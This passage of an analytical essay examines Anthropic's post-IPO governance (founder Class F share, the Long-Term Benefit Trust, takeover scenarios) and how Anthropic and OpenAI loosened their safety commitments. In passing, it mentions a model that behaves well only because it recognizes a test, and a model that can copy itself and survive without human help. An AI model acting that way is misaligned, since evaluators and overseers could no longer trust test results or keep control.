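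| Seat | Director | Who elects the director |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Class F and Class A |
| 2 | Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Class F and Class A |
| 3 | Not yet named in September 2026 | Class F and Class A |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| 5 | Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust |
| 6 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
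| 7 | Vacant in early October 2026 | The trust |

The founders decide the first three elections because the Class F share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. The trust has power over the other four seats, but one of them requires an additional approval, according to Zinner.

Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him five months later. That left the trust and the other shareholders with three directors each. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive normally breaks board ties, as loops points out. A delay in filling a trust seat can therefore give the deciding vote to the executive the trust is supposed to supervise.

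Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. Anthropic uses the exemption that comes with this status to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise need independent members. The trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. Amodei and her brother run the company that the trust's directors oversee, so the notice gives one of the executives being overseen a chance to object to a new trustee, though not a veto.

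### One share with 50.1% of the votes

At Google and Meta, each super-voting share carries a fixed number of votes, so selling new voting stock gradually dilutes the founders. Anthropic fixed the founders' percentage instead. If Class A shareholders have *V* votes, the Class F share has

(50.1 / 49.9) × *V* ≈ 1.004*V*.

If there are 12 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 12.05 billion votes. If Anthropic sells another three billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains about three billion votes and keeps 50.1% of the total. Anthropic can therefore raise any amount of money without weakening the founders' control.

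The founders hold the share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, and a majority of them decides how to vote. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, objects that any four of the seven can therefore control the vote. He also notes that the members do not include Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom many people call a co-founder. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's reply that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", but this does not explain why he has no say in the vote.

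Four people are still harder to sway than one. Zuckerberg can reverse a policy at Meta on his own, and Musk can do the same at SpaceX, but Dario Amodei needs three co-founders to agree before using the Class F share. Requiring four votes protects against one founder's impulse or illness, but less against a mistake that all seven share, which is a real risk in a group that left OpenAI together and has stayed united since.

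If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three on a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes are cast for it, 60% of the Class F votes are too, and it passes.

A founder loses membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three are left, two of them can direct the majority vote. In September, Reuters described an early copy of the filing that counted the founders "or their successors". If successors count toward the three, the Class F share could stay in force after the original founders have left or died.

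### The comparison with Palantir

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* likened the plan to the founders' voting control at Palantir, a data analysis company that listed in 2020. Palantir's three founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, hold Class F stock with a variable number of votes. Added to the votes on their other shares, these generally give them 49.999999% of the total vote, as long as they and their affiliates together keep at least 100 million shares. Any two of the three can decide how the Class F votes are cast.

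Anthropic's founders have a slightly stronger position in a shareholder vote than Palantir's. Their 50.1% is a majority by itself, and the votes on their own Class A shares add to it. But for a safety commitment, it matters more that Palantir's founders use their votes to elect the whole board, while the same kind of share at Anthropic elects only three of the seven directors.

### How little the founders must keep

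Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and can give away 98% of them without losing a say over the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg. Each founder must therefore keep about 4.8 million shares to retain that say.

The gap between the founders' votes and their ownership can be estimated from other figures in the filings. If the charitable fund's 846.8 million shares were 5% of the company, Anthropic had about 17 billion shares before the offering. The offering and private sale brought the total to about 18 billion, of which at least a third are Class N. The table assumes that there are 12 billion Class A shares and that the founders vote all their stock the same way.

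| Founders' combined holding | Share of the stock | Share of the general votes | Votes relative to ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 billion shares (before selling or giving any away) | 9.3% | 57% | 6 times |
| 336 million shares (after giving away 80%) | 1.9% | 51.5% | 28 times |
| 34 million shares (the minimum) | 0.19% | 50.2% | About 270 times |

The table's middle row shows the most likely future, because each founder has pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, so the founders' votes may fall more slowly than the table suggests.

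The ratio in the last row is far higher than any of the founders discussed so far could reach. Zuckerberg's is 4.5, and Palantir's founders would reach about 12 if they kept only their 100 million shares. At Anthropic's minimum, a decision that destroyed $1 billion of the company's value would cost the seven founders less than $2 million in total. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, a dollar of private benefit to the founders could justify more than $500 of damage to the company.

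By the same arithmetic, a founder who wants to delay a dangerous model would lose almost no money by doing so, and much of the financial temptation to rush is gone. But ambition, rivalry or honest error could still lead founders to rush, and shareholders would have no financial leverage over them in any of these cases. The percentages slightly exaggerate the founders' indifference, since 4.8 million shares were still worth about $400 million at the offering price, and few people ignore a fall in the value of a holding that large.

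### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security research group; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, and Anthropic's shareholders have no vote in the choice. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

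The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the filing as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise managers, but they cannot order anyone to withhold a model. Their real power is to choose and remove directors, who can overrule or dismiss managers. The charter in force before the listing also entitled the trust to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Advance notice is useful because the trust could do little about a sale it learned of afterward.

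Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers support this view, since they have run large organizations and advised governments, but none of the four is known mainly for research on AI safety. Anthropic, however, describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

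Technical expertise may matter less than independence for judging whether managers have kept a promise. A former central banker knows how to refuse powerful people who want something now. But many of the hard questions about AI are technical, such as whether a test would detect a model that behaved well only because it recognized the test. Trustees and directors without technical expertise have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators. The members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant experience in medicine, where companies must test products before selling them, but he is not an AI specialist either.

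Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move raises a question about trustees' independence, because a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason not to anger its managers. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee. A waiting period between the two roles would remove much of the concern.

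### What could remove the trust

Class T stock has no expiration date, but there are several ways the trust could lose its power.

The first is by agreement. loops found that the September 2026 charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust consented and large majorities of several other classes approved. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust.

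Earlier accounts of the trust said holders of 85% of the stock could override it. That threshold is not among the provisions loops found in the September charter. If it exists, it is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point. Its effect would depend on how the agreement counted votes. If it counted the general votes, outside shareholders could never reach 85% alone, and the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it.

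Anthropic's October filing seems to have added another way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few matters. Requiring their agreement is better than letting the founders act alone. But many employees own Anthropic stock, work for the founders and admire them, so they may be a weak check when the founders want to release a profitable model and the trustees want to wait, which is the dispute where the trust is most needed.

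Critics have also complained that outsiders cannot examine the trust's rules. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, republished in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque and said its governing provisions were undisclosed. loops asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict how the trust chooses directors. The prospectus partly answered this complaint by explaining how trustees are appointed. But a summary cannot replace the agreements themselves, because a single clause about amendment or removal could decide whether the trust survives a dispute.

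Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T stock passes to someone without the trust's duties. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This would protect the mission much less than the trust does, because new directors could balance it differently against shareholders' interests.

The division of power between the founders and the trust makes the charter harder to change. The founders have enough votes to pass an ordinary amendment on their own, but the board must propose it first, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust's directors can propose an amendment but cannot pass it without the founders' votes. Unlike Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders therefore could not use a board they had chosen themselves to delete a safety clause from the charter.

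### A rich hostile bid

Suppose a competitor offers twice the market price for every share of Anthropic. All the outside shareholders accept, including Amazon and Google, whose Class N shares become Class A when the bidder buys them. The bidder now owns 90.7% of the company but has only 45.2% of the general votes, and it cannot elect any directors.

The founders might also be tempted to sell. At Dow Jones, the controlling family only had to accept the offer for the takeover to succeed. At Anthropic, founders who sold nearly all their stock would lose their places in the Founder LLC, and the Class F share would end. The bidder would then have every Class A vote but could still elect only three of the seven directors.

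The bidder could not elect those three directors at once, because the board becomes staggered when the Class F share ends, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. While the trust keeps its four seats, no number of elections would give the bidder a majority of the board. The staggered board matters most if the trust has also lost its power, because the staggered terms would then be the main obstacle left.

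A buyer therefore needs the support of the trustees or the directors they choose. The trustees have no financial interest in the price, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives the directors a better legal basis for refusing a bid than Airgas's board had. These protections are probably the strongest defense against a hostile bid at any AI company that has sold shares to the public. They are weaker against a friendly deal, because the voting rules would not prevent a sale if the founders and the trust's directors both came to believe that a buyer would do more for the mission.

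### A shareholder revolt over a delayed model

Suppose Anthropic delays a new model by six months for more safety tests, many of its customers leave for a competitor, and its stock falls by half. A group of investors then nominates three directors who promise a faster release.

Even if every outside Class A shareholder voted for them, the challengers would get about 43% of the votes and lose. As at SpaceX, the SEC's 67% rule would also require them to solicit the founders' votes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The challengers' best hope would be to divide the founders, because if the founders deadlock, the Class F share is voted in line with the Class A votes. Even if the challengers won all three seats, the directors chosen by the trust could outvote them, provided the trust had filled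 its four seats.

Anthropic's suppliers could apply more pressure than its shareholders. The company has committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delays a product, it may therefore lose financing at the same time as sales. No share structure protects against that, because lenders can withhold money without having any votes.

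Anthropic could afford this delay. By Mowshowitz's account, it had about $131 billion on hand in October and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and private sale. Together that is more than three times the commitments due in the first year. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would still have to pay for computers it had ordered in the expectation of rapid growth. Its founders' votes can protect a costly safety decision from shareholders only while the company can pay for it.

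### Five founders leave

If five founders left, two would remain in the LLC. Unless successors counted toward the minimum, the Class F share would end after 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the staggered terms would begin.

At Snap, the death of one founder gives the survivor more power, and at SpaceX, Musk's heirs could inherit his control. Anthropic's founders have no comparable personal control over their majority. Losing that majority would not put the company up for sale, and the trust would still elect four directors. Anthropic would probably also remain a controlled company, because that status comes from the trust's power as well as the founders' votes.

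Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, which would give the largest role to trustees chosen by earlier trustees. They might be more independent than the founders, or they might know less about the models and defer to the chief executive. The trust has never governed without the founders. Its five-month vacancy on the board is a small but discouraging sign of how closely it attends to its main job.

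The departure of only some founders could be more dangerous. If four founders resigned because they thought Anthropic had become careless, the remaining three would keep the Class F share, and two of those three could direct it. The four who left would have only the votes on their own Class A shares. They could protect the mission better by staying in the LLC, where they would be a majority of the seven.

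### Founders and trust in conflict over a release

Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think its safety tests are inadequate. The trustees cannot stop the release themselves, but they can ask the directors they elected to stop it, and replace any who refuse. If all four of their seats are filled, those directors could outvote the other three and hold the model back. They could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, though he would stay on the board because the founders elect him.

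This takes time, and a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trustees would have to learn of the disagreement early, agree among themselves, and find a qualified replacement for any director who sided with the founders. The seat that needs an extra approval could be harder to fill. If it stayed empty, the board might split three against three, and Dario Amodei would break the tie under the old charter's rule.

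The founders could respond by asking employees to join them in overruling the trust, or by threatening to leave. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave with him. The legal power of Anthropic's trustees to remove the chief executive might deter a reckless release only if the founders believed that the trustees would use it and that the staff would stay.

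The trust's directors could also want to sell a model that the founders want to withhold, and they could then replace the chief executive with someone more willing to sell it. Zuckerberg and Musk face no such risk, so their arrangements would better protect a founder who stays committed to the mission. Anthropic has given up some of that protection to gain a check on founders who abandon the mission. That seems a reasonable exchange, because nobody can tell at the listing whether the founders will stay committed.

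The founders and the trust's directors can check each other only when they disagree. Anthropic's safety commitments are mostly company policy, which the company has revised several times with the trust in place. If both groups agree to weaken a commitment, no one else with a vote, including the public shareholders, can stop them.

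## When the people in control change the commitments: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety commitment in February 2026, almost nine months before it had any public shareholders. OpenAI removed a limit on its investors' profits in 2025 and has not yet gone public. In both cases, the people already running the company made the change, and founders' votes protect least against that danger.

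### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels, each requiring stricter precautions against theft and misuse than the one below. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The company wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, that it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules and that the pause was perhaps the most notable of them.

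In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The company could imagine loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

The company then revised the policy eight times in less than three years. Three of the versions show how the promise changed.

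| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its precautions fell behind its models | None, short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Until the required security was in place | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without them |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only for models that can largely automate AI research | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |

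The allowance for rivals in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in a footnote. Anthropic promised that if it used the allowance, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes in the July version that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It also publishes a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause.

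Even the remaining promise to delay depends on a threshold that Anthropic has redefined twice since February. Under the July definition, a model crosses the threshold if it replaces all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The second test would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, but whoever defines the threshold also controls every promise that depends on it.

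### Who approved the change

When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it said that changes need the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust cannot veto changes, and it had not yet chosen most of the directors when the board approved version 3.0. Its appointees became a majority that April, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026.

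The trust has since gained some powers over the company's risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. According to Anthropic's log of changes (2026), the trust can now request an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers. Both the board and the trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous. These are real vetoes, but they are in a policy that the board can rewrite after a consultation, so the trust's only sure way to keep them is to replace the directors it elects.

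Nothing in Anthropic's prospectus suggests to investors that the company will restore its old promise. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. On his reading, the company will admit outside evaluators but wants any limits on the pace of AI development to apply to the whole industry. He adds that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI faster, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the same filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

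Anthropic still supports a slowdown in principle. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a June post in which the company said a slowdown could help societies adapt if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) said that its old policy had partly worked. The policy had led the company to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But the company had expected dangerous capabilities to be obvious when they arrived, and they were not. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies, however, gave ambiguous results and were out of date by the time they finished.

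Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once the danger was clear, but the American government had moved toward promoting AI. Some of the precautions needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to take. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought that this would go against the policy's purpose.

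The central argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Much of the dispute is about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't adopt similar rules. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was giving up the option to change course ("binding ourselves to the mast"). His account of the warning fits the 2025 footnote well but the 2023 text less well, because the 2023 exception was for emergencies such as a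 reckless rogue state, which are far more serious than ordinary competition.

A LessWrong commenter, replying under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies, and had said only that Anthropic would revise it as it learned more. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as abandoning a commitment not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes the original rule as a commitment to pause, but is sympathetic to the change. GovAI agreed that no company could solve the problem alone and found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, but warned that companies with similar policies might now weaken theirs.

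*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames money for the loosening of Anthropic's commitments, noting that each change came at a higher valuation, from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. This is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that any change would have fit the pattern. The essay's better point is that investors had paid for years of rapid growth, which a long pause would interrupt.

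Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, though its argument about competition may well be right. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had ever had to stop.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

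In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would replace the cap with ordinary stock. He argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI also abandoned its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control.

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It gave up its claim under the cap to all profits above a fixed multiple, a claim that would have been worth most if OpenAI became one of the richest companies in history.

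The two attorneys general attached conditions before letting the deal proceed:

- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a model's release.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

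The second condition goes further than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors only have to balance the mission against profit. The main weakness is that nearly the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards when the deal closed, and they are unlikely to dismiss themselves. Altman was on both, and the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI agreed to add a second such director within a year.

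### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. The first version, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that OpenAI still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

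OpenAI said it would use this clause only after confirming that the risks had changed, acknowledging the adjustment publicly, and judging that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition on overall risk may also be easy to meet, because once one dangerous system is available, a second can seem to add little. If five developers reason this way in turn, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk grows a great deal.

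By May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had written almost the same exception into their commitments. Neither OpenAI's controlling nonprofit nor the trust with growing power over Anthropic's board prevented this.

### OpenAI's plans for a listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, about a week after Anthropic, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. By late October, OpenAI was expected to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026).

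A confidential filing lets a company negotiate its disclosures with the SEC in private. OpenAI must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before marketing the shares, so outsiders may have little time to examine the terms. Under the 2025 arrangement, public shareholders would own part of the company while the foundation chose its board. OpenAI might seek different terms before it lists, including extra votes for Altman or other executives, but it would have to notify the attorneys general of a significant change.

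### Which pressures votes can block

Both companies cited competition as the reason for their exceptions, and no voting structure affects what a rival releases. Extra votes can help founders tolerate losing customers. But Anthropic's leaders had come to believe that stopping alone would make the world less safe, and more votes would only have made it easier for them to act on that belief.

A company's need for capital gives investors influence partly through votes, but they can also exert pressure without them. OpenAI's investors could not outvote its nonprofit board, so they attached conditions to their funding. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a $40 billion round that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of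 the year. Suppliers of computing power have similar leverage over Anthropic through its long-term contracts.

Governments can press a company to loosen its limits or to restrict its models. In late February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's founders held out without super-voting shares, in the same month that they gave up the pause. The company lost a $200 million contract and sued. A judge blocked the label in March, but a second one was still in force in June. That month, the Commerce Department also barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. Its shareholders could not have forced or prevented the suspension.

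Staff can defend a commitment, as Google's employees did in 2018, or undermine the people enforcing it, as OpenAI's employees did when they forced Altman's return. Their power comes from their ability to leave. Anthropic's policy gives employees more power by protecting those who report violations and by giving at least 200 staff the complete risk reports. Until July 2026, however, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to receive them.

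A voting structure reliably blocks only one of these pressures, investors voting to replace the board, and that played no part in either company's change.

### Suing a controller in Delaware

A controlling shareholder has some legal duties to the others. Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, disliked a plan by independent directors to liquidate part of the business, so he used his votes to change the bylaws and remove two of them. In January 2024, three months before he dismissed McRitchie's suit against Meta, the judge, Laster, ruled that controllers can generally vote as they like. But when they use their votes to change how the company is run, they must not knowingly or through gross negligence harm it or its other shareholders. Laster found that Lampert had acted in good faith to stop a plan he reasonably thought destructive. Laster later awarded the other shareholders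 damages because Lampert had bought them out for too low a price.

This duty would rarely protect a safety commitment. A founder who drops a costly safety test usually raises short-term profits, so the other shareholders may have nothing to complain about. The duty does not extend to the public. A founder can also change a policy as a director or executive, without a shareholder vote, and courts seldom second-guess ordinary business decisions.

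Delaware weakened the duty further in March 2025. Under amendments known as Senate Bill 21, controllers no longer owe damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Shareholders must prove something worse, such as disloyalty or bad faith. The amendments also limited the records that shareholders can inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, so a shareholder who suspected that a founder had overruled the safety team would ordinarily not see any emails about it.

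Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, so shareholders can also sue directors for failing to balance profit and mission if they hold 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million was about 24,000 shares, so a small fund or a wealthy critic could qualify. Winning would be much harder, because directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that some sensible person would approve. In a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong reviewer argues that a board could dismiss the chief executive for the mission's sake and win in court even if this badly hurt shareholders. That is probably correct, but the same discretion protects a board that gives the mission less weight.

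### False statements and state attorneys general

Securities law punishes companies for making false statements, but not for breaking promises as such. In an ordinary fraud suit, investors must show that a company deceived them knowingly or recklessly about something important, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. Investors who sue over a false statement in a prospectus don't have to prove intent. A company making its first public offering also lacks the legal protection that established companies have for their forecasts.

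A safety commitment is easiest to enforce this way when it describes what the company does now. "We test every model before release" is false if the company skipped a test, but "We aim to lead the industry in safety" is so vague that a court would probably dismiss the claim. Anthropic's newer wording, with its voluntary framework and public goals, is closer to the vague kind. A company that openly revises its policy deceives nobody. If the share price rises when a company drops its tests, investors have no loss to recover.

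State attorneys general can act without owning shares or showing a loss. They supervise OpenAI's charity and have obtained conditions that no shareholder could have won. They have no such role at Anthropic, which is an ordinary business in this respect. California's SB 53 gives the state's attorney general some power over both companies, partly because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its safety framework. But Anthropic covers its legal obligations in documents separate from its scaling policy, so breaking a promise in that policy would not necessarily break the law. An attorney general is also a politician with a limited budget and many other cases, and a successor may have different priorities.

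### Devices that would bind the founders

A commitment binds founders only if changing it requires the consent of someone they do not control.

| Device | Whose consent the founders need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charter term protected by an outside body's class of stock | The outside body's | The body may be timid or too close to the founders |
| Approval right written into company policy | The outside body's, until the board rewrites the policy | The board can remove it |
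| Contract with a government or nonprofit | The other party's | The other party may agree to a change or never sue |
| Agreement among rival developers | The rivals' | All the important ones must join, and competition law may forbid it |
| Compulsory notice before a change | Nobody's | It only delays the change |

The charter term is the strongest device a company can adopt alone. Anthropic could create one by giving the trust's existing class of stock a veto over any change that weakened certain safety rules. It would need to change "in consultation with" the trust to "with the approval of" the trust in its current policy, then put the rule in the charter, where the board could not remove it alone.

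A safety veto has to be drafted carefully. In 1989, a Delaware court ruled that shareholders with a right to vote on harmful charter amendments had no vote when a merger had the same effect. In 1998, the state's Supreme Court gave another group of shareholders a vote because their charter mentioned changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without such words, a safety veto might disappear if the founders merged the company into a new one. It would also have to cover sales and licenses, or the company could move its best model to a subsidiary that the veto didn't cover.

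One advantage of a contract is that it can impose a financial penalty for changing a commitment. For example, a developer could deposit $5 billion with a nonprofit and lose the money if an independent evaluator found that the developer had released a model without the promised tests. The penalty would deter even founders who own little stock, as long as the company needed the money.

Advance notice is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and Anthropic has slightly weakened its notice requirement. Under the 2025 policy, the company had to publish changes before they took effect. It can now publish them on the day they take effect. If it had to publish them 90 days ahead, staff, trustees and journalists could object while the old rule still applied.

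### The case for keeping commitments flexible

A founder in 2023 could easily have bound a company to the wrong rules. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company later found that this made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. The policy also required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help, but Anthropic later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. The policy included a numerical safety margin that nobody yet knew how to measure. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds. If such details had been in the charter, correcting them would have required a shareholder vote, and a rival or a hostile investor could have sued over trivial breaches.

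A fixed promise can also do harm. A company that had bound itself to publish its models' weights, as Meta seemed to promise in 2024, would have to release a model even after learning that it could help someone build a biological weapon. A company bound to pause might have to stop work on defenses that other people urgently needed.

These are good reasons to leave test schedules, thresholds and technical safeguards to people who can revise them quickly, but weaker reasons to let the same people decide whether they have any duty to stop. Most of Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025 concerned methods, while the one in February 2026 removed the duty to stop, and the same procedure was enough for both. A charter could let managers revise the tests but require an outside body's consent to release a model that failed them. If a pause would make the world less safe, the founders would have to persuade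 that body, which would own no stock that could lose value if it refused.
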